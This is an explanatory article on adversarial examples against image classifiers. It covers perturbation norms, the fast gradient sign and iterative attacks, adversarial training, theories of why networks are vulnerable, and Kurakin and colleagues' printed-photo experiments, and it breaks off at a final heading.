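# Adversarial Examples and the L-Infinity Norm: How Small Perturbations Fool Image and Speech Classifiers

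## What adversarial examples are and how a perturbation is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The input may be a photograph to be classified or a recording to be transcribed. The difference between the altered input and the original is called the perturbation, written δ. In the best-known cases, a person cannot tell the two images apart even side by side, yet the model's answer changes from right to wrong.

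Most research on adversarial examples concerns images, and most of it limits the largest change that δ can make to any one pixel value. This measure, the L-infinity norm, is simple to state and compute, but it is much less clear how well it corresponds to what people see and hear.

### From pixel values to class scores

A digital image is a list of numbers. A grey-scale image of h by w pixels has hw numbers, one per pixel. A colour image has 3hw, because each pixel has one number each for red, green and blue. Image files usually store whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers mostly rescale these to between 0 and 1, so one step of brightness is 1/255.

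An image classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one score for each class. The network first computes raw scores, called logits, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) denotes Z(x). It then applies the softmax function, which turns the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. People read these numbers as probabilities, and the label is the class with the highest one. The function also depends on its parameters θ, the many internal numbers set during training.

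Training uses a loss, a number that is larger when the model's output is worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for one image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The training program uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters θ, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. Backpropagation applies the chain rule layer by layer, starting from the output. The program then changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

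An attacker can compute gradients as in training, but hold the parameters fixed and change the image instead. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry per pixel value, and the entry's sign shows whether brightening or darkening that value raises the loss. One backward pass computes every entry, so for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels the attacker gets all 3,072 with roughly the computation of one training step. The gradient is only reliable close to the current image, so many attacks take small steps and recompute it after each.

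### Spam, malware and ostriches

The first adversarial examples against a learned classifier were spam emails. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, date its start to work on email filters in 2004 and object to the habit of dating it from 2014. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who knows how the filter works. The filter was naive Bayes, which gives each word a weight according to how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, and adds up the weights. In the simplest version of the game, the spammer could only add words, losing 1 point for each word and gaining 20 for a message that got through, so adding more than 20 words was not worthwhile. The spammer's best strategy is to add the words that lower the total most, one at a time, until it falls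 below the filter's threshold.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages in their original form and all 481 after the spammer's additions. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the filter still missed 408.

The greedy plan works because naive Bayes adds up fixed weights. Many people hoped that nonlinear models would be safer. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tried their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files. Only 0.025% of the files got past it, which they attributed to the nonlinearity. But they had designed the attack for linear models. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) used the gradient to build an attack for nonlinear models. Their program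 changes the sample step by step to lower the classifier's "malicious" score. If the sample moves beyond a set distance from the original, the program moves it back to the edge of the permitted region.

They also tested the attack on PDF files, representing each file by its keyword counts. Keywords are easy to add to a PDF but hard to remove without breaking the file, so they allowed only additions. Between 5 and 10 additions were enough to get nearly every malicious file past a linear support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin). Neural networks resisted the plain version of the attack much better, but only because their score was almost flat over large regions, which left the attack with no useful gradient to follow. Adding a second term to the objective, which drew the file towards known legitimate ones, allowed the attack to make progress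 again.

Biggio and colleagues also made a handwritten "3" pass for a "7". The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey-scale images with 784 pixels each. Here they limited the sum of all the changes to 5,000 grey levels, enough to turn about 20 pixels from black to white or to shift every pixel by about 6 levels. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, remark that a person can easily pick out the altered digits.

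Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced invisible perturbations in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and gave adversarial examples their name. According to Biggio and Roli, their original aim was to find out what deep networks had learned, not to study security, so they searched for the smallest change that would move an image into another class. They expected to see the background or the shape of the object change, but they could hardly see any change.

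Their search starts from an image x and a wrong label l chosen in advance, and asks for the shortest δ, in ordinary Euclidean distance, for which the network assigns the label l to x + δ while every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly for a deep network is too hard, so they solved an easier problem, which Carlini and Wagner restate as:

minimise c · ‖δ‖₂² + loss(x + δ, l), with all values of x + δ between 0 and 1

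The loss measures how far the network is from classifying the image as l, so lowering it pushes the image towards that wrong class. The first term, weighted by c, penalises distance from the original image. The program tries a series of values of c and keeps the shortest δ that still produces l. The L-BFGS attack is named after its solver, a standard optimisation routine that uses successive gradients to estimate how the function curves. The attack is slow because each image takes many rounds of optimisation, whereas the fast gradient sign method, which followed in 2014, takes a single step.

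Szegedy and colleagues ran the search on three kinds of network. For MNIST, they used linear classifiers, small networks with two hidden layers, and a classifier on top of an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its own input). For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they used AlexNet, the convolutional network that made deep learning famous in 2012. For the third, they attached a car detector to a network of about a billion parameters, trained without labels on about ten million YouTube images. They found a close adversarial example for every image they tried. AlexNet classified every example in one set as "ostrich", with an average distortion of 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps of brightness out of 255.

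On one of the MNIST networks, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of 0.063 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits almost unreadable to a person, but the network still labeled about half of them correctly. The effect of a change depends much more on its direction than on its size, and random noise almost never has a direction that causes errors.

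### Transferability

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether such a direction is an accident of one network's training. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B on the first half, with different layer sizes, and network C on the second half, with the same layer sizes as A. They then altered the test images to fool A and ran all three networks on the altered images. The table gives the share of images that each network misclassified.

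| Test images | A | B (same data, other layer sizes) | C (other data, same layer sizes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest perturbation that fools A (about 0.06) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of about the same size | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| The perturbation for A, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

People often cite this experiment to show that the same perturbation fools networks trained on different data. The perturbation does fool them, but at its original size it fooled network C on only 5.9% of the images, compared with about 2% when there was no perturbation. The 43% in the third row, for the larger perturbation, is stronger evidence. The smallest possible perturbation moves the image barely past A's boundary between classes, so another network with a slightly different boundary can still classify it correctly. A larger step in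 the same direction moves the image further past A's boundary, so small differences between networks matter less. The networks in this experiment were also small and had no convolutional layers. For convolutional networks, Szegedy and colleagues had only first impressions from AlexNet.

Transferability is the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) distinguishes transfer between networks of different design, between different learning techniques (such as from a neural network to a support vector machine), and between models that perform different tasks. An attacker who cannot look inside a model can train a substitute, use the substitute's gradient to make an adversarial example, and send that example to the target. Biggio and colleagues had already attacked their PDF detectors this way, and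 attacks using a substitute trained on only 100 files worked almost as well as attacks with full knowledge of the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) applied the approach to commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google.

According to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), Liu and colleagues found in 2017 that adversarial examples meant to cause any error transfer easily between large image models, but those built to produce a particular wrong label seldom produce that label on another model. This limit matters for several later attacks.

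### Threat models

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change. Without one, the claim that a classifier resists adversarial examples means very little.

As to what the attacker wants, an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce one output chosen in advance. Targeted attacks are harder, and much harder with the thousand classes of ImageNet than with ten digits. With only two classes there is no difference. (Some of the security literature uses the words otherwise. Biggio and Roli speak of "error-specific" and "error-generic" attacks, and keep "targeted" for attacks aimed at a particular user or set of inputs.)

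In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker knows nothing about the system, since even an outsider knows what it is for and, with images, that the inputs are pixels. They call the cases between white-box and black-box gray-box. Carlini and Wagner assume full access and argue that this is realistic because an attacker without it can train a substitute model.

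Adversarial examples belong to the class that NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters inputs to a trained model but does not touch the training data. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines the threat model by the set of perturbations the attacker may use. An attack succeeds if δ belongs to this set and the model gives its highest score for x + δ to a wrong class. For this definition to make sense, no perturbation in the set should change what the image shows, because if the attacker could repaint a cat as a dog, "dog" would be the right answer.

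Szegedy and colleagues fixed the error and looked for the smallest perturbation that caused it. Biggio and colleagues had already done the reverse, fixing the maximum size of the perturbation and looking for the worst error within that limit. Biggio and Roli consider this the better test of security, because a real attacker has no reason to stop at the first image that barely fools the classifier. Both approaches require a way to measure the size of a perturbation.

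### Three ways to measure the same change

Three measures dominate the literature, and all go by the name of norms:

- The L0 norm is the number of coordinates that change, however much each one changes. (For colour images many researchers count whole pixels.)
- The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length: square every change, add the squares, take the square root.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate.

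In an image with five pixel values, the perturbation δ = (3, −4, 0, 0, 12), measured in brightness steps, changes three values, so its L0 norm is 3. Its L2 norm is √(9 + 16 + 144) = √169 = 13, and its L-infinity norm is 12. The perturbation (6, −6, 6, 6, −6) has almost the same L2 norm, about 13.4, but its L0 norm is higher, at 5, and its L-infinity norm is lower, at 6. Which perturbation is smaller therefore depends on the norm, and none of the three norms determines which one a person would notice first. Carlini and Wagner, who built attacks for all three, concede that none is a perfect measure of human perception and decline to say which is best.

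The attacker's budget, written ε, is the maximum allowed size of the perturbation, as measured by the chosen norm. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) calls the set of all images within that distance of the original a norm ball. This set is an actual ball under the L2 norm, but it is a cube under the L-infinity norm because each coordinate can change by up to ε independently.

The difference between ball and cube is much larger at the scale of a real image than in five dimensions. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. The usual perturbation budgets for CIFAR-10, which Croce and colleagues adopt for their benchmark, are 8/255 in the L-infinity norm and 0.5 in the L2 norm. A perturbation that moves every value by the full 8/255 has an L2 length of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is about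 three and a half times the usual L2 budget. This length is a maximum, because values already near black or white may not have room to move that far.

An attacker limited to an L2 length of 0.5 can change at most 254 of the 3,072 values by 8/255, or all of them by about 2.3/255 each. The attacker could also change a single value by half the full range, which is about sixteen times the L-infinity limit of 8/255. Each limit therefore allows some changes that the other forbids. The L-infinity limit allows a small change to every value but no large change to any, while the L2 limit allows larger changes if fewer values are changed.

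The L2 figures also depend on the size of the image. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet models, has 150,528 values. Changing each value by the same 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 12.2. An L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over that photograph, would change each value by a third of one brightness step, less than an ordinary image file can record.

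## The fast gradient sign method and the first L-infinity budget

The first argument for the L-infinity norm came from the limited precision of 8-bit image files, which discard any change smaller than one brightness step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a classifier therefore has no good reason to classify two images differently if every pixel value differs by less than one step. Because this condition applies to each value separately, they wrote it as a limit on the largest change in the perturbation δ: ‖δ‖∞ < ε, where ε is small enough for the sensor or the file format to discard.

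Taken literally, the argument justifies only very small budgets. Saving an image erases any change of less than half a step, so an attacker who must supply an ordinary image file has to change some pixels by at least a full step. The paper's best-known picture, a panda that the classifier GoogLeNet labelled a gibbon, is at about this limit, since its ε of 0.007 is roughly one step on the scale to which GoogLeNet converts its input. The other experiments used much larger budgets, which need a different justification.

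### From a linear score to a network

The attack is easiest to derive for a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the products to get a score, w·x. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. Because the budget limits each δᵢ separately, the attacker can maximise the products one at a time. The best choice is +ε where the weight is positive and −ε where it is negative, which makes every product equal to ε|wᵢ|:

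best δ = ε · sign(w), which raises the score by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

The sum of absolute values is the L1 norm of w. It is the dual of the L-infinity norm, which means it equals the most that a perturbation of L-infinity size 1 can add to the score. The L2 norm is its own dual, so an attacker with an L2 budget of ε moves in the direction of w and adds ε‖w‖₂ to the score. In general, the dual of the Lp norm is the Lq norm for which 1/p + 1/q = 1.

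A network's loss J(θ, x, y), where y is the correct label, is not linear in the image. Close to x, however, it is approximately J(θ, x, y) + g·δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Putting g in place of w gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one backward pass. It uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a pixel value that hardly affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly. For logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, FGSM finds the worst perturbation in the budget exactly. For a deep network, it finds the worst perturbation for a linear approximation of the loss, which may or may not be close to the worst one for the network itself.

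### Why random noise does so little

Suppose a linear score for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 weights, all of size 0.01 but with different signs, and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.0314. Changing one pixel value by the full budget moves the score by 0.01 × 0.0314 = 0.000314. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the score rises by 3,072 × 0.000314, or about 0.96. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical total (its standard deviation) is √3,072 × 0.000314, or about 0.017. Both perturbations have the same L-infinity norm and the same L2 norm, but the first moves the score about 55 times as far as the second typically does.

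The factor of 55 is √3,072. When n contributions of equal size have the same sign, their sum grows in proportion to n. When the signs are independent, the variances add up, so the typical sum grows only as √n. The ratio of the worst case to the random case is therefore √n, which increases with image size.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a version of this for L2 distance. In d dimensions, random noise has to be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation before it changes the label. The result holds for linear classifiers and for nonlinear ones whose class boundaries do not curve too much. If an attacker can search only a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor drops to √(d/m), so an attacker confined to 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum. For one linear classifier in 2,500 dimensions,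 *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) reports that robustness to random noise is at least 15 times robustness to adversarial noise.

### What a single step achieved

Goodfellow and colleagues tried FGSM on softmax regression, which is a single linear layer followed by the softmax function. They also tried it on maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs, and on radial basis function (RBF) networks, whose units respond strongly only to inputs near a stored point.

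| Model and data | ε | Error on FGSM images | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network, MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Averaging the outputs of twelve separately trained maxout networks hardly helped. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of adversarial examples made with the gradient of the whole ensemble, and 87.9% of those made with the gradient of only one member.

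A budget of 0.25 is about 64 brightness steps, which is too large to justify by sensor precision. Goodfellow and colleagues justify it in a footnote by the nature of MNIST, where nearly every pixel means either "ink" or "no ink". A black pixel at 0 can rise to 0.25 and a white one at 1 can fall to 0.75 without crossing the midpoint, and people can still read the digits. This argument is reasonable for MNIST, but it relies on readers being able to ignore the change, whereas the original argument was that a camera could not record it. It also does not carry over to photographs, where the shades between black and white matter. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 is even harder to interpret, because it applies to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of about 0.5 and is not a share of the brightness range.

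### The first practical adversarial training

Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training data, but their slow L-BFGS attack made this impractical on any scale. With FGSM, each new example costs about one extra backward pass. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the average of two losses, one for the original image and one for its adversarial version:

½ J(θ, x, y) + ½ J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)), y)

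The program recomputes the adversarial images from the current parameters throughout training, so the network has no fixed set to memorise. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the procedure as minimising the worst-case error against an adversary. Madry and colleagues later based their training method on this idea.

On MNIST at ε = 0.25, adversarial training cut a maxout network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also improved accuracy on ordinary digits. A maxout network with 240 units per layer had an error of 0.94% without adversarial training. Enlarging it to 1,600 units per layer caused overfitting and raised the error to 1.14%, but adversarial training lowered the larger network's error to an average of 0.782% over five runs. The adversarially trained network's average confidence on the adversarial images it misclassified was still 81.4%.

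Two control experiments tested whether training with random noise of the same size would work as well. In one, Goodfellow and colleagues randomly added or subtracted ε at every pixel during training, and the error on FGSM images was 86.2%. In the other, they drew each pixel's change uniformly between −ε and ε, and the error was 90.4%. Random noise failed because it hardly changes the score, as the arithmetic in the previous example shows, so the network was almost never trained on a difficult image.

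The 17.9% is the error under one attack, and the paper's transfer results suggest that the true worst case was higher. FGSM images made from the original network's gradient caused 19.6% error on the adversarially trained network, slightly more than images made from the trained network's own gradient. A single step along its own gradient therefore did not always find the worst perturbation within the budget. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio later replaced the single step with several smaller ones.

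For logistic regression, adversarial training on the worst perturbation is exactly equivalent to subtracting ε‖w‖₁ from each example's margin, the amount by which its score falls on the correct side of the boundary. This resembles L1 weight decay, an older technique that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. But weight decay keeps pushing the weights down however well the model does, whereas the adversarial penalty fades once the margins are large. In practice, maxout networks trained well on adversarial images with ε = 0.25, while a weight-decay coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the training error above 5%.

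Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, extended the comparison to deep networks. To a first approximation, training on FGSM images amounts to adding ε/2 times the L1 norm of the loss gradient to the ordinary loss. They trained CIFAR-10 networks both ways and got nearly the same accuracy and vulnerability.

### Convenient mathematics and human sight

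The derivation of FGSM does not depend on how people see. The L-infinity norm makes the attack simple because its limit splits into a separate condition for each pixel value. This also helps in a search with many steps, because after each step a program can clip every value to the interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, and then to the valid range from 0 to 1, without looking at any other pixel. An L2 budget also has a closed-form step, but the length of an L2 perturbation depends on all the pixels, so clipping one affects how much the others can change. An L-infinity budget also allows the same change to each pixel value at any image size, whereas an L2 budget, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note, has to grow as √d, where d is the number of pixel values.

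The sensor argument bears on perception only for the smallest perturbations, which the camera or the file loses before anyone could see them. It gives no way to rank larger perturbations, which nearly all the experiments use. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call the norm a "reasonable but arbitrary choice". In their example, changing the top left pixel by ε has the same L-infinity norm as changing the entire image by ε, although a person would not see the two changes as equally large.

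### Is linearity the cause?

Szegedy and colleagues had suspected that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks creates adversarial examples in tiny pockets scattered through the space of images. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Designers choose piecewise linear units such as maxout because they make training easier, but many small changes to the input then add up as they do in a linear score. The success of FGSM is evidence for this explanation, since a step based on a linear approximation should fail if the function's slope changes sharply between nearby images. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST digit along the FGSM direction, the class scores changed linearly over long stretches and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε.

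They also used linearity to explain transferability. If all networks trained on the same task resemble the linear classifier for that task, they should make the same mistakes. A maxout network and softmax regression gave the same wrong label to 84.6% of the adversarial images that fooled both. For the maxout network and an RBF network, which is much less linear, the figure was 54.3%.

Tanay and Griffin disputed the inference that high dimension makes classifiers vulnerable. If the weights and pixels keep the same typical sizes, adding pixels increases w·δ and w·x in the same proportion. They enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. To fool the classifier on 99% of the test digits, they needed a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, which is almost the same change per pixel.

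Simon-Gabriel and colleagues make a different correction. Networks are normally initialized with weights of typical size 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs, so the damage from an aligned perturbation should grow as √d, not d. This prediction is consistent with Tanay and Griffin's result. Initial weights are random and unrelated to the image, so the contributions to w·x mostly cancel, and the score stays about the same size while the attack gets stronger. In the enlarged-digit experiment, the weights had learned the shape of the digits, so the contributions to w·x added up, as the perturbation's did. Experiments are needed to tell which case a trained deep network resembles. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained a convolutional network at each size. After ordinary training, the L1 norm of the gradient still grew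 as √d, and the networks became more vulnerable as the images got larger. Adversarial training weakened this growth and, when strong enough, removed it.

Enlarging an image by copying pixels adds no detail, so Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, instead shrank high-resolution images to four sizes. They took the most robust of sixteen models at each size and measured the squared error per pixel that an L2-type attack needed to fool it on 90% of the images. From 64 to 400 pixels a side, the required error fell by a factor of about 6 for photographs of food and more than 20 for AI-generated pictures, which the models classified by generator. Larger inputs are thus easier to attack in practice, but the researchers leave open whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional data or the design of the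 networks.

Linearity and high dimension are not enough to produce adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin built two classes of 100 by 100 images, each with random noise in the left half. The right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise and weigh the right half evenly. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the classifier's boundary, and that change is easy to see. Tanay and Griffin conclude that adversarial examples arise when the boundary tilts so that it lies close to the data, along directions in which the data hardly vary.

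In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to the data. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, and call it useful if the number correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker within the budget can destroy or reverse that correlation. Ordinary training rewards anything that predicts the label, so a network learns non-robust features along with the ones people recognise.

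To test this, they took every CIFAR-10 training image, picked a new class at random, added a small perturbation that made a standard network assign the image to that class, and relabelled the image to match. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with a dog labelled "ship", for example. A new network trained only on this set reached 63.3% accuracy on correctly labelled test images, against 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible content would misclassify the test images. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real images of the new class.

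A companion experiment bears more directly on the linearity explanation. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that preserved mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set produced a classifier that resisted attacks on the original test images. A control set, built in the same way from a standard network, gave almost no robustness. Both classifiers were trained the same way, so a fault common to all such networks cannot fully explain their vulnerability. The linearity and non-robust-feature accounts are still partly compatible. Thousands of faint correlations, each with a small weight, are a good example of non-robust features, and a linear sum lets an attacker reverse them all at once.

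Ilyas and colleagues allow that adversarial examples may have other causes. They mention examples by Nakkiran that do not transfer between networks and cannot be used to train a new network to classify real images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights, and separates them from examples that use non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, arguing that a network should be able to learn good general representations from really useful features alone.

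Recent papers agree that the cause of adversarial examples is an open question. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that networks are vulnerable because they store more features than they have neurons, so the features interfere with one another. In small artificial models, changing how much the features overlapped changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the overlap. In a full-size image network, they report only that adversarial training changed the overlap.

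Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that linearity does not explain why multi-step attacks work better than FGSM. They attribute adversarial examples to the size of the region that a network confidently assigns to each class. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this region extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while the real images of a class vary in about 10 by the same measure. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy, but this correlation does not show which causes which.

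The latest measurements support one part of the 2014 account and complicate another. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around 100 CIFAR-10 test images for perpendicular directions in which the boundary is close. In a standard network, the perturbations were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction, and the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly. This fits Goodfellow and colleagues' broad adversarial regions much better than isolated pockets. But adversarial training made the boundaries flatter, which is odd if excessive linearity causes the vulnerability. The derivation of FGSM suggests an explanation, because the damage it predicts depends on the L1 norm of the gradient, and a function can be almost perfectly linear and still have a small gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average size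 of the gradient predicted a network's vulnerability almost exactly, whichever training method they had used. Researchers still disagree about why ordinary training makes that gradient so large.

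## Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's printed photographs

In early attacks on neural networks, researchers fed altered pixel values straight into the classifier. Someone who wants to fool a robot or a surveillance camera can only change what is in front of the lens. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, tested whether perturbations of a few brightness steps still work under that restriction. They printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone, and ran the classifier on the photographs. For these tests they developed a stronger version of FGSM, which later attacks and defences build on.

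### Many small steps instead of one

Where FGSM takes a single step of the full budget, the basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

X₀ = X,  Xₙ₊₁ = Clip{Xₙ + α · sign(∇J(Xₙ, y))}

Here X is the original image with pixel values from 0 to 255, y is its correct label, J is the loss and α is the step size. The Clip function returns any pixel value that has strayed outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. For a single pixel value that started at X and has now reached X′, it is:

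Clip{X′} = min{255, X + ε, max{0, X − ε, X′}}

The max keeps the value from falling below 0 or more than ε below the original, and the min does the same at the upper end. Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of 1 and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which is 20 steps for ε = 16. They chose this rule of thumb to give the attack enough steps to reach the edge of the budget without making the experiments too slow.

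Suppose a pixel value starts at 120. With ε = 16, it can range from 104 to 136. Its path might look like this:

| Step | Sign of the gradient | Value after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 120 |
| 1 to 3 | + | 121, 122, 123 |
| 4 | − | 122 |
| 5 to 18 | + | rises by 1 each time, to 136 |
| 19 and 20 | + | 136 (137 before clipping) |

FGSM would have moved this value to 136 in one step. If the gradient's sign had changed at every step, BIM would have alternated between 120 and 121 and ended at 120 after 20 steps, whereas FGSM would still have moved the value by 16. BIM can therefore produce a finer perturbation than FGSM within the same L-infinity budget.

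Both attacks only push the image away from its correct label. ImageNet has a thousand classes, many of them nearly alike, so the result may be no more interesting than one breed of sled dog mistaken for another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore added a targeted variant, the iterative least-likely-class method. It takes the class that the classifier considers least probable for the clean image, y_LL, and steps towards it:

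Xₙ₊₁ = Clip{Xₙ − α · sign(∇J(Xₙ, y_LL))}

The minus sign is there because lowering the loss for y_LL raises its probability. With this attack, a dog can become an aeroplane.

### Why the budget stopped at 16

Kurakin and colleagues first compared the three attacks on digital files, using the ImageNet classifier Inception v3, all 50,000 validation images, and budgets (ε) from 2 to 128. FGSM halved top-1 accuracy (the share of images whose highest-scoring label is correct) even at ε = 2. Larger budgets hardly strengthened the attack until ε passed 32, and accuracy came close to zero only at 128, where people can no longer recognise the picture. BIM reduced accuracy more than FGSM did when ε was below about 48. The least-likely-class attack fooled the classifier on most images even with a small budget.

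Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio limited all further experiments to ε ≤ 16. They judged that people see such perturbations as slight noise, if at all, but the paper reports no test with human viewers. The attacks already cause many errors within that limit, which is about sixteen times the change allowed by the sensor-precision argument for the L-infinity norm.

### From the printer to the phone

For each attack and each budget (2, 4, 8 and 16), Kurakin and colleagues ran two experiments with 102 images each. In the average case, they picked the images at random. In the prefiltered case, they picked images that the classifier labelled correctly in clean form and wrongly in adversarial form, with at least 80% confidence in its top label. The prefiltered case represents an attacker who can choose which picture to show.

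Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed clean and adversarial versions side by side, several pairs to a sheet, with a QR code in each corner. They photographed the sheets by hand in ordinary indoor light, with the phone pointed roughly straight at the page. They deliberately left the lighting, distance and angle otherwise uncontrolled, so that a perturbation relying on exact pixel values might fail. A program then located the QR codes, corrected the perspective and cut out each picture. It discarded any photo in which it could not find all four codes, which typically removed 3% to 6% of the images.

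Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio defined the destruction rate to measure how often a transformation, in this case printing and photographing, undoes an attack. It is the share of images labeled correctly when clean and wrongly when perturbed that the classifier labels correctly again after the transformation. If an attack fools the classifier on 60 images it had labeled correctly, and the classifier labels 15 of the photos correctly, the rate is 25%.

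The table gives top-1 results for ε = 16. The first four columns of figures are for the average case. Each attack had its own random sample, so the accuracy on clean photos differs from row to row.

| Attack | Accuracy on adversarial files | Accuracy on adversarial photos | Accuracy on clean photos | Destruction rate | Destruction rate, prefiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
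| BIM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

Photographing the printed images reversed the order of the attacks. At ε = 16, the least-likely-class attack was almost perfect on the files, but in photos it left accuracy only 11 points below that for clean images. FGSM, the weakest attack on the files, was the strongest in photos. At ε = 4, the least-likely-class attack had almost no effect in photos, with 75.8% accuracy on adversarial images and 76.8% on clean ones, while FGSM still reduced accuracy from 72.5% to 52.9%. Each figure comes from only about a hundred images, so gaps of a few points mean little, but the reversal at ε = 16 is much larger than that.

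In the prefiltered results, Kurakin and colleagues were surprised to find that, for both iterative attacks, the camera destroyed more of the adversarial examples that had fooled the classifier with high confidence than of the random ones. With FGSM, the confident examples survived better than the random ones, and an attacker who chose them could expect about 95% of the photos to get a wrong label.

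The destruction rate makes the attacks look somewhat more robust than they are, because photographing also causes errors. In the prefiltered case, the classifier labelled every clean file correctly, but only 77% to 96% of the clean photos, depending on the sample. Some adversarial photos would therefore have been misclassified even without the perturbation, yet the destruction rate counts them as surviving attacks. It also counts any wrong label as a success, so it does not show how often the classifier still chose the least-likely class after photographing.

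All these tests were white-box. Kurakin and colleagues also showed some of the printed images to a phone app that ran a different classifier. The app recognised a clean picture of a washing machine and mislabelled the adversarial versions, but they did not measure a success rate for this demonstration.

### Why the finer perturbations disappeared

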